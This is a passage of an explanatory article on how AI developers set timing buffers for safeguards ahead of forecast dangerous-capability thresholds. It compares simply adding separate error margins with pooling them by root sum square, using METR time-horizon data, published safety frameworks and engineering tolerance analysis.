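# Adding or pooling timing buffers for independent errors in AI capability forecasts

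## What a timing buffer is and why the way of combining margins matters

A timing buffer is the extra time an AI developer allows in case a dangerous capability arrives sooner than forecast. Companies that build the most advanced AI models try to predict when a future model will, for example, give amateurs serious help with a biological weapon. Safeguards against this take months to build. A developer that schedules them to be finished on the predicted date will be late if the capability arrives early. Developers therefore start the work earlier, by the length of the buffer.

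An AI capability forecast can be wrong for several reasons, and a careful developer sets aside a margin of time for each. To choose a start date for the work, the developer has to combine these margins into a single buffer. It can add them, or it can pool them with a formula that engineers use for small manufacturing errors. Pooling gives a shorter buffer but is valid only under certain conditions. With ordinary numbers, the choice of method moves the start date by months.

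### Thresholds, crossing dates and lead time

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In most of them, the developer describes a dangerous capability in advance and compares its models' test results with that description. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a typical threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

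The crossing date is the date on which a model first reaches the threshold. It is hard to pin down in practice, because a developer can be unsure how close even a finished model is to the threshold, and a future model is harder to judge. For example, thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's finding, from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the cyber threshold and another for biological information.

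Build time is how long the safeguards take to make and test. They include filters on what a model will answer, monitoring of accounts, and protection of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Lead time is how long before the forecast crossing date the work must start:

lead time = build time + buffer

Subtracting the lead time from the forecast crossing date gives the start date.

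### Four terms from statistics

The *standard deviation* measures how spread out a set of errors is. Suppose a developer looks back at four old forecasts and finds that the crossings came 7 months early, 1 month early, 1 month late and 7 months late. The errors average zero, even though every forecast missed. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared error. Here the squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, so the standard deviation is 5 months.

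A *percentile* marks a position in a ranked list. If 100 past forecasts are ranked from the crossing that came latest relative to its forecast to the one that came earliest, and the 95th came 6 months early, then the 95th percentile of the early error is 6 months. Only five crossings came even earlier relative to their forecasts. When errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 95th percentile is about 1.645 standard deviations from the centre, so it is a little over 8 months for the forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 months. No developer has 100 past crossings to rank, so most percentiles in this field will rest on an assumed curve.

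*Coverage* is the probability that the buffer is at least as large as the actual error in the early direction. Suppose a developer uses a 7-month buffer for 20 forecasts. One crossing comes 9 months early, and the other 19 come less than 7 months early, on time, or late. The buffer was long enough 19 times out of 20, a coverage of 95%. Late crossings count as successes because the safeguards are ready before they are needed.

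Two errors are *independent* when knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. For example, an unlucky batch of test questions can make a model look weaker than it is, and chip deliveries can run ahead of plan, but neither makes the other more likely. If each error has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding its margin, the chance that both do is 1 in 400. For three such errors, the chance that all do is 1 in 8,000. This arithmetic doesn't hold if the errors share a cause, as when one research breakthrough both speeds up progress and makes the old tests misleading.

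### The running example

One invented forecast serves for all the calculations that follow. Its numbers are fictional, picked so that the sums come out even. A developer expects a model to cross a threshold in 12 months, and the safeguards take 4 months to build. It allows for three sources of error:

- Evaluation noise, random error in measuring what a model can do today: 3 months.
- Input uncertainty, error in the assumed growth of computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency: 2 months.
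- Model error, from choosing the wrong shape of trend or the wrong link between a test score and the threshold: 6 months.

The developer has set each margin at 95% confidence against an early crossing. Evaluation noise alone would therefore bring the crossing forward by more than 3 months in only 1 case in 20.

| | Linear addition | Root-sum-square pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 months | √(3² + 2² + 6²) = √49 = 7 months |
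| Lead time | 4 + 11 = 15 months | 4 + 7 = 11 months |
| Start of work | 3 months ago | 1 month from now |

With no buffer, the work would start in 8 months. Adding the margins gives a buffer of 11 months rather than 7 because it sets aside enough time for all three errors to reach their full margins at once in the same direction, which for independent errors is the 1-in-8,000 event above. The 11-month buffer also protects against other bad combinations, such as a very large model error and small errors elsewhere. If the errors are independent, bell-shaped and centred on zero, the 11-month buffer has about 99.5% coverage, and the 7-month buffer has the 95% that the developer chose for each margin. The third section derives both rules.

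A developer who starts today has 8 months of buffer, one more than the 7 that pooling requires and three fewer than the 11 that adding requires. The choice of rule therefore still matters, even though the start date that adding calls for passed three months ago. A developer who pools can start now with enough buffer, while one who adds also has to find three more months by delaying a training run or shortening the build.

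### What developers and the EU currently require

Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) contains something close to a timing buffer. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to test how near a model is to a capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. For each of these levels it also sets an "alert threshold" that is "marginally earlier". A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so staff, with outside experts as needed, judge how close the model is and write a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If they judge that the model is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may instead move the alert threshold to keep what the company calls its "safety buffer" appropriate. The company may also test more often when progress speeds up.

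Gemini 3.1 Pro is an example of this mechanism. According to Google's model card, which the website ConductAtlas reproduces in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but not the critical level. Google kept deploying safeguards in that domain. By October 2026, the company could no longer rule out that a third model was approaching the critical level.

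This buffer is a distance in capability, and turning it into months takes an estimate of how fast models improve. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, gave a rough scale. Google DeepMind then aimed to test its models every time effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power) grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and the buffer had to span the gap between rounds. Version 3.1 sets no such interval. It calls for a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version changes substantially. It also gives no size for the buffer and no method for building one up from separate margins. In its commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomes a new tier of lower thresholds but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment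 with limited outside accountability, and the buffer is a fair example.

No later version seems to have filled the gap. The list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page ended with 3.1 in late July 2026, and Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon still uses that version's terms.

In the EU, the nearest equivalent is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 1.1, signatories forecast a crossing date by estimating when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give the estimate as a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled with other providers. They have to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind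 it. A distribution is more useful here because a planner can read the 95th percentile directly from it.

Measure 4.1 is about whether a model's risks are acceptable. Signatories commit to build a safety margin into that judgment, and the margin has to take account of uncertainty in three places:

- the sources of risk, for example capabilities that improve after the assessment;
- the assessments themselves, for example tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the track record of similar assessments;
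- the safeguards, for example protections that attackers get around.

These do not match the three margins in the running example. Improvement after the assessment is a question of pace, so it is similar to input uncertainty. Tests that fail to draw out a model's abilities are a measurement problem, but they always make the model look weaker, and an error with a fixed direction needs different treatment from noise. The last item is not a forecasting error, because a model could cross the threshold on exactly the predicted day and its safeguards could still fail. The Code's margin is also a margin on risk and need not be expressed in months.

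The measures contain no rule for combining the three uncertainties. The margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose, and a signatory could defend either adding or pooling under that wording. Measure 4.1 refers to one safety margin, while Measure 7.2 requires signatories to report the details of their "safety margins" to the EU's AI Office. Under the plural wording, a developer could choose to list the parts separately, which would at least let a regulator see them.

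Industry guidance is similar. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes practices among its members. They may leave "buffer room" for better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, which users often find in the months after a release. When direct evidence is thin and they rely on expert judgment, they may apply safety margins for the uncertainty. The report includes no formula for combining the buffer with the safety margins, and it treats projections of future capability as only indicative. For now, a developer with several margins has to choose its own rule for combining them.

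### What each mistake costs

If the buffer is too short, a model crosses the threshold before its safeguards are finished. One consequence is that the developer may have to delay a finished product. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model over a misuse threshold does not go on general release until the company's governance body accepts the remaining risk. Signatories to the EU Code commit under Measure 4.2 to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model as necessary when its risks are not acceptable.

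Holding back the release does not remove the danger, though. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some models can be dangerous before deployment, because they can act on their own in ways nobody anticipated or because a sophisticated adversary could steal the weights during training. If the late safeguard is the security around those weights, they remain exposed to theft until it is ready.

Starting too early uses money and staff time, and some of the work may prove unsuitable. Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it cannot always predict what will suit models beyond the current frontier. A team that begins a year ahead therefore has to guess which safeguards will be needed. The company also accepts that strong security slows research. For models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, it recommends very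 strong protections "even though they may have substantial innovation costs".

A long buffer also makes warnings less credible. In the running example, the developer who adds the margins has to announce that the work is already three months overdue. If the errors really are independent, a buffer that long is too short only about once in 200 forecasts. Managers who hear "overdue" for one threshold after another, then see the thresholds crossed on time or late, will reasonably start to discount the word, perhaps just before the forecast where it matters.

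The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to test too many models rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. That argument is good for a test that takes a few days or weeks, but weaker for a safeguards programme that takes months and has a separate early start for every threshold. A developer who thinks 95% is too low for a catastrophic risk can openly choose 99% and pool the margins at that level. In the running example, under the same assumptions, this gives a buffer of about 10 months.

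## Expressing each source of forecast error in months

The running example's margins of 3, 2 and 6 months are invented. A real developer has to estimate its margins from evidence that comes in different units. A test result might be uncertain by a few hours of task length and the pace of progress by a few weeks per doubling, while two reasonable trend lines might give different forecasts. Adding or pooling the margins makes sense only once they are all in months and at the same confidence level.

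### The forecast formula

To forecast a crossing date, a developer needs a measure of capability that grows at a fairly steady rate. The best known is the *time horizon*, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives a model a set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve relating task length to the model's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

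Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they double in about the same time again and again. The forecast is then the number of doublings left, multiplied by the time each one takes:

T = D × log₂(threshold / current level)

T is the number of months until the crossing, D is the doubling time in months, and the logarithm is the number of doublings between the current level and the threshold. In the running example, suppose the current level is 320 minutes, the horizon that METR (2026) published in January for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the threshold is 2,560 minutes, or about 43 hours. The threshold is 8 times the current level, which is three doublings, so at 4 months per doubling the crossing is 12 months away.

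The threshold is invented, and newer models have overtaken Opus 4.5. A real threshold, such as one for help with cyberattacks, would need its own measure, but the formula works for any measure that doubles at a steady rate. T is counted from the date a model reached the measured level, which can be well before anyone publishes the result. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and often publishes later than that.

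Each term in the formula moves the forecast differently:

- **Current level.** If the model is one doubling better than its test result, one fewer doubling remains and the crossing comes D months early, which is 4 months here. Half a doubling costs 2 months.
- **Threshold.** If the danger begins at half the assumed level, the crossing also comes D months early.
- **Doubling time.** An error in D counts once for every doubling that remains. If D is 3.5 months rather than 4, three doublings take 10.5 months and the crossing comes 1.5 months early.

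For small errors, the total shift in T is therefore about D times the error in the threshold, minus D times the error in the current level (both in doublings), plus the number of remaining doublings times the error in D. The first two terms don't depend on how far away the threshold is, but the third grows with distance, so errors in the pace of progress matter more, relative to measurement errors, for more distant thresholds. A half-month error in D would shift T by 3 months for a threshold six doublings away, compared with 1.5 months for one three doublings away.

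### Evaluation noise

METR gave its 320-minute estimate a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In minutes the interval is lopsided, with 150 below the estimate and 409 above it. In doublings it is much more even, at 0.91 below and 1.19 above, and doublings are what the formula needs. The conversion takes four steps:

1. The interval spans log₂(729 / 170) = 2.10 doublings.
2. On a bell curve, a 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard deviations to each side, or 3.92 in all. The standard deviation is therefore 2.10 / 3.92 = 0.54 doublings.
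3. At 4 months a doubling, that is 2.1 months.
4. The margin for 95% confidence against an early crossing is 1.645 × 2.1 = 3.5 months.

The multiplier falls from 1.96 to 1.645 because the interval leaves 2.5% of cases outside at each end, while a buffer has to cover only early crossings and can leave 5% outside at that end. An early crossing happens when the model is better than its test result, so a cautious developer might use only the upper half of the interval, which gives 4.0 months. Both figures are a little above the 3 months in the running example.

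Better tests shorten this margin. METR's older set of 170 tasks had only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more. On that set, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, which the same four steps convert to a margin of 5.9 months. METR's new set has 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, and using it cut the margin by more than two months. For a developer that is short of time, writing more long tasks may be easier than starting a safeguards programme two months sooner.

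The 3.5 months is still too low, because METR's interval covers only some of the noise. METR calculates the interval with a *bootstrap*, which means it repeatedly resamples its own results at random (families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts) and measures how much the recalculated horizon varies. This captures luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts, but it treats the human completion times as exact. METR had measured those times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

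*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, which widened the intervals by 14%. If that applies on the doubling scale, the margin rises from 3.5 to 4.0 months. The post also tested an error shared by all the human times, about as large as the typical difference between people. This error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 4.8 months at the example's pace. It cancels out if the developer sets its threshold on the same scale, since the formula uses only the ratio of the two levels, but it matters when the threshold refers to real working time.

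The testing software adds some noise too. When METR ran its old tasks on two testing systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other, a difference of 1.7 months at the example's pace. OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 94 and 78 minutes. The interval also leaves out the bias from tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do.

These gaps grow as models improve. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the example's threshold is 43 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, came out in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A developer with models near such a threshold should expect a wider interval than the one for Opus 4.5. In January, one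 of the main researchers behind the time horizon work had already complained in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Input uncertainty

For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The interval is 54 days wide, so the standard deviation is 54 / 3.92 = 13.8 days for each doubling. Over three doublings, the standard deviation is 41 days. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 68 days, or about 2.2 months, close to the 2 months in the example.

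This calculation is easy, but it measures how precisely the past results determine the average past pace. The developer needs to know how the pace might differ over the next year, which depends on what drives the pace.

Models improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's computing power doubles twice a year because it spends more and chips get cheaper. Better algorithms add the equivalent of one more doubling a year, so effective compute doubles three times a year. If each doubling of effective compute also doubles the time horizon, D is 12 / 3 = 4 months.

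Suppose the developer has misjudged the algorithms. If they add two doublings a year, effective compute doubles four times a year, D falls to 3 months, and the crossing comes after 9 months rather than 12. If they add none, D rises to 6 months and the crossing comes after 18. The two mistakes are the same size, but the first brings the crossing forward by 3 months and the second delays it by 6, because D is inversely proportional to the growth rate.

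A developer can use this to set a margin without METR's interval. It picks the growth rate that it thinks has only a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded and calculates the crossing date at that rate. The margin is the difference between that date and its main forecast. If algorithms contribute two doublings a year in the fast case, the margin is 3 months. This method uses what the developer knows about its own budget and chip orders, which public trend lines don't include.

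METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much the pace of AI improvement can change. METR spent August to October 2026 inside the company with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimated speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range, which accounts for more sources of uncertainty, was 1.3 to 3.

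If the developer in the running example were moving 1.9 times as fast as its fitted trend, three doublings would take 6.3 months and the crossing would come 5.7 months early, far more than a 2.2-month margin would cover. The newest model in METR's January table is Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so the fitted interval includes almost no data from the period of the speed-up.

The Anthropic result has weaknesses. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate real improvement. It also warned that growth in the earlier years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

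The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR attributed about 80% of it, with a lot of uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, a developer can forecast D fairly well from its own budget. If METR is right, D gets shorter as the models get better, and a formula with a fixed D will give dates that are too late.

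The pace could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicts a return to a slower trend in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer can multiply a small budget quickly by moving computers from other work, but it can't keep doing so once the budget is large. The Anthropic findings suggest that this slowdown had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026.

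METR's interval is also an imperfect stand-in because its bootstrap resamples the same tasks as the interval for the current level. It therefore already includes some evaluation noise, and the errors in level and pace are not fully independent.

### Model error

A forecaster may choose the wrong kind of trend or the wrong measure, and estimates of evaluation noise and input uncertainty don't account for either error.

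The plainest example is the choice of how much history to include. METR fitted an exponential trend to three periods and found doubling times of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. At those rates, three doublings take 19.4, 12.9 and 8.7 months respectively. The longest forecast is more than twice the shortest, even though the data overlap heavily. Choosing between the forecasts depends on whether progress has followed one steady trend since 2019 or moved to a faster one.

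The curve might not be exponential. In its original paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The data since then may favour some acceleration beyond an exponential. If the first doubling took 4 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, three doublings would take 10.8 months rather than 12.

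**From test results to a time horizon.** A second group of choices affects the current level. The study of modelling assumptions that METR (2026) published in March examined these by reanalysing the same test results in different ways. METR has about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. The standard analysis gives a model this chance of success on a task of length t:

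success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR had already found a mistake in how it fitted this curve, which made the curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. (The January figures date from before the correction.)

METR then tried eleven alternatives, including curves with a ceiling just below 100% success and simple rolling averages. It used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main test case because that model was closest to the limit of the tasks, so the choice of curve mattered most. It also removed the publicly available tasks, and estimated the effect of errors in the human completion times by adding noise and extrapolating back to no noise. The table converts METR's results to months at 4 months per doubling, with the threshold and the pace unchanged.

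| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Shift in crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the fitting mistake | down by up to 20% | up to 1.3 months later |
| Using a different curve | down by up to 35% | up to 2.5 months later |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% | 0.6–0.9 months later |
| Correcting for noise in human times | down 25–40% | 1.7–2.9 months later |
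| Using private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | down 40% | 2.9 months later |

A few failures on very short tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. The standard curve gives strong models an almost perfect success rate on these tasks, but they do occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the Opus 4.6 horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results.

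METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A standard curve with the same steepness for every model made the best predictions. Most of the alternatives gave a horizon inside the original interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

Almost every change in the table delays the crossing, so on this evidence, a developer that used the standard analysis would have forecast the crossing too early. But some of the alternative curves raised the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, by as much as 100%, so a threshold that depends on reliable performance could arrive up to 4 months sooner. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, which moves the crossing 1.4 to 2.2 months earlier.

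In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally difficult. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-4 are under 4 minutes, so a trend fitted to data since 2023 includes some of these easy doublings and may overstate how quickly the harder ones will come.

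**From the measure to the threshold.** The largest errors can come from the link between the test and the danger. Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check. Naam compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. If horizons double every 4 months, those gaps equal 20 and 21 months.

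OpenAI's figures make the gap look smaller at a 50% success rate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. METR had put Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, at about 12 hours on its benchmark, which suggests a gap of about two doublings, or 8 months. OpenAI's agents also completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, their horizon on real work at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Results also depend on how strictly the work is scored, which is a bias to correct rather than a reason for a wider margin.

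The pace of progress is also uncertain for a threshold outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of 2 to 6 months across science questions, mathematics contests and software, so three doublings would take between 6 and 18 months. If a developer applied a 4-month doubling time from software to a field that doubles every 2 months, the crossing would come 6 months earlier than forecast, which would use up the example's entire margin for model error.

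**Turning rival models into a margin.** A developer usually has only a few rival models, and they are not a random sample of anything. It could take the standard deviation of METR's three forecasts, which is 4.4 months, and multiply by 1.645 to get 7.2. More than half of that spread comes from the slowest trend, though, and a slow trend is no reason to expect an early crossing. It is better to work from the fast side:

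1. Choose the most credible model for the main forecast, for example the trend since 2023, which gives 12.9 months.
2. Find the gap to the fastest credible rival. The trend since 2024 gives 8.7 months, so the gap is 4.2.
3. Estimate the chance that progress will be at least as fast as this rival.
4. Use that chance to convert the gap to 95% confidence.

If the chance is 1 in 20, the 4.2-month gap is itself the 95% margin. If it is 1 in 8, the gap is 1.15 standard deviations on a bell curve, so the 95% margin is 4.2 / 1.15 × 1.645 = 6.0 months, the figure in the running example. If it is 1 in 4, the margin is about 10 months, and the developer should probably change its main forecast as well.

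The result depends mostly on step 3, which no data settle, so model error is the least certain of the three margins as well as the largest. More testing won't narrow it much, and the list of rival forecasting models may leave out the right one. A developer should write down which rival models it considered and the probability it gave each, so that others can challenge those choices.

### Putting every margin at the same confidence level

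Different teams tend to report uncertainty in different ways. An evaluations team may quote a 95% interval and a forecasting team an 80% margin, while an executive gives a best guess. Combining these figures as they stand gives a buffer with no clear meaning. For errors that follow a bell curve, the conversion is:

new margin = old margin × (new multiplier / old multiplier)

The table below gives the multipliers as numbers of standard deviations. Its last column shows the example's 6-month margin for model error restated at each level.

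| Confidence against an early crossing | Multiplier | Same error, restated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 months |
| 80% | 0.84 | 3.1 months |
| 90% | 1.28 | 4.7 months |
| 95% | 1.645 | 6.0 months |
| 99% | 2.33 | 8.5 months |

Suppose the forecasting team reports model error as "3 months", meaning 80% confidence, and a planner pools it with margins of 3 and 2 months at 95%. The resulting buffer is 4.7 months, which gives about 86% coverage, instead of the 7 months needed for 95%. A best guess is even worse as a margin, because it is a 50% figure and includes no protection.

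The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% margin, and the upper end of an 80% interval is a 90% margin. A planner who used half the width of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 as a 95% margin would get 4.2 months rather than 3.5.

The bell curve is a reasonable approximation for evaluation noise measured in doublings. It is much less reliable for model error, where extreme surprises may be more common than a bell curve predicts, so scaling a model-error margin from 80% to 99% confidence involves a lot of guesswork. A developer that wants 99% confidence should estimate the 99% case directly where it can.

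METR's 50% and 80% time horizons are a trap here, because those percentages are success rates on tasks and have nothing to do with confidence in a forecast. The formula for the success curve links the two:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, METR's standard analysis gave a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of a little over 1 hour. These horizons are more than three doublings apart, or about 13 months at the example's doubling rate. If a developer measured its current level at 80% success but set its threshold at 50%, its forecast of when it would cross the threshold would be about 13 months too late, which is a larger error than any of the margins in this section.

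## Adding margins or pooling them by root sum square

Once every margin is in months and at the same confidence level, a developer can add the margins or pool them. Both rules come from tolerance analysis, the branch of engineering that predicts how small errors in separate parts build up in a finished product. Engineers have compared the two rules since at least the 1950s, and their examples help show when each one works.

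### A stack of machined parts

No machine cuts a part to exactly its design size, so designers give each dimension a tolerance, the amount by which it may miss. Chase, in *Minimum-Cost Tolerance Allocation*, gives the example of a shaft that turns in two bearings inside a housing. Seven dimensions in a row determine the free space at the end of the shaft, which should be 0.020 inch, plus or minus 0.015 inch. The seven tolerances, in thousandths of an inch, are 1.5, 8, 2.5, 2, 6, 2 and 2.5.

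The margins add up to 24.5 thousandths, far over the limit of 15, but pooling them gives 11.1, which is comfortably within it. A designer who adds them has to make the parts to tighter tolerances, which raises the cost of each assembly from $9.34 to at least $11.07. Pooling lets the designer loosen some tolerances and lowers the cost to $8.06, but about 3 assemblies in 1,000 won't fit.

Each source of error in a forecast corresponds to a part, its margin corresponds to that part's tolerance, and the buffer corresponds to the total error that the design must allow for.

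### Adding: every error at its limit

Suppose that each error has a hard limit, so that error number 1 is never larger than T₁ in either direction, error number 2 is never larger than T₂, and so on. The total error is

total = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

where each e is an error and each a is a *sensitivity coefficient*, the amount by which the total moves when that error grows by one unit. The total is largest when every error is at its limit and pushes the same way:

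largest total = |a₁|T₁ + |a₂|T₂ + … + |aₙ|Tₙ

The absolute value bars mean that the sign of a coefficient doesn't matter, because a negative coefficient only reverses the direction in which an error does the most damage.

The coefficients can change which part matters most. Chase's second example is a one-way clutch, used in lawn mower starters, in which rollers wedge between a hub and a ring. The clutch works properly only if the angle at which a roller meets the ring stays within 1 degree of its design value. The tolerance on the roller's radius is half the tolerance on the ring's diameter, but an error in the roller changes the angle four times as much as an equal error in the ring. The roller therefore contributes 0.24 degrees to the total, the ring 0.12, and the hub 0.61. The three add to 0.97 degrees, just inside the limit, and pool to 0.66.

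In the forecast, each coefficient is the number of months by which its error moves the crossing. The margins already include the coefficients, so in the running example every coefficient is 1. The coefficients matter again when the forecast changes. If the threshold were six doublings away instead of three and the other margins stayed the same, the margin for input uncertainty would double to 4 months. The added buffer would grow by 2 months, to 13, while the pooled buffer would grow by only 0.8 months, to 7.8.

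Both rules treat the total error as a weighted sum of the individual errors, which is only approximately true for a forecast. Suppose evaluation noise and input uncertainty both reach their full margins of 3 and 2 months. The model is then 0.75 doublings better than it looked, and the doubling time is 3⅓ months rather than 4. The remaining 2.25 doublings take 7.5 months, so the crossing comes 4.5 months early, half a month less than the sum of the margins. The approximation is cautious in this case, but it becomes less accurate as the errors grow.

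Scholz (1995) notes in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, that if the tolerances of machined parts add up to no more than the assembly's limit, and every part is within its tolerance, every assembly will fit "with mathematical certainty". This holds however the errors are distributed and whether or not they are related. But the factory has to check every part and throw out the ones that exceed their tolerances.

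A forecaster has no equivalent check, because nobody can measure the error before the crossing happens. Errors can exceed a 95% margin, so adding such margins gives a long buffer but doesn't guarantee that it is long enough.

### Pooling: variances add

The *variance* of an error is the square of its standard deviation. For an error that averages zero, it is the average of the squared error. Take two such errors, e₁ and e₂. The square of their sum is

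(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

Averaged over many cases, the first two terms are the two variances. If the errors are independent, the product e₁e₂ is positive about as much as it is negative, and it averages zero. The variance of the sum is then the sum of the variances. (If the errors tend to move together, the product doesn't cancel, and the formula needs an extra term for their covariance.) The same holds for any number of independent errors, with each coefficient squared:

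σ² = a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + … + aₙ²σₙ²

The σ on the left is the standard deviation of the total. If each margin is the same multiple k of its standard deviation, so that T₁ = kσ₁ and so on, multiplying both sides by k² and taking the square root gives the pooling rule:

buffer = √(a₁²T₁² + a₂²T₂² + … + aₙ²Tₙ²)

Engineers usually set k at 3, which on a bell curve leaves 99.73% of parts within tolerance. The running example uses 1.645, which gives 95% confidence against an early crossing. Either works as long as k is the same throughout. PTC's *Types of Tolerance Stackup Analyses*, a guide to the company's engineering software, lists among the method's main assumptions that the ratio of tolerance to standard deviation is the same for every dimension and for the result.

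The running example, step by step:

| | Margin (months) | Standard deviation (margin / 1.645) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise | 3 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| Input uncertainty | 2 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Model error | 6 | 3.65 | 13.30 |
| Total | 7 | 4.26 | 18.11 |

The variances in the last column add up to the total in the bottom row, and the other figures in that row are calculated from it. The square root of the total is 4.26 months, and multiplying that by 1.645 gives 7 months.

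Scholz explains the difference between the rules with a box. If the box is 3 units long, 2 wide and 6 high, walking along its edges from one corner to the opposite corner covers 11 units, and the straight line through the middle is 7 units.

Adding the margins gives a buffer of 11 months, or 2.58 standard deviations of the total error, which provides 99.5% coverage on a bell curve. Three equal margins that add to 11 months would give 99.8%, and margins of 1, 1 and 9 months would give 97.6%. A developer who adds margins therefore gets more than 95% coverage but doesn't choose the exact level, which depends on the margins' relative sizes.

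The added buffer also depends on how finely a team lists its sources of error. Suppose the 6 months for model error cover two independent mistakes of equal size, one in the choice of trend and one in the choice of measure. Each has a margin of 4.24 months, because √(4.24² + 4.24²) = 6. Listing the two separately raises the added buffer from 11 to 13.5 months but leaves the pooled buffer at 7. Adding margins therefore gives a longer buffer to a team that analyses its errors more carefully, even though its forecast is no worse.

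### Conditions for pooling

Scholz names the assumptions that engineers usually make when they pool margins, and warns against accepting them at face value. Forecasters who pool timing buffers have to make the same assumptions.

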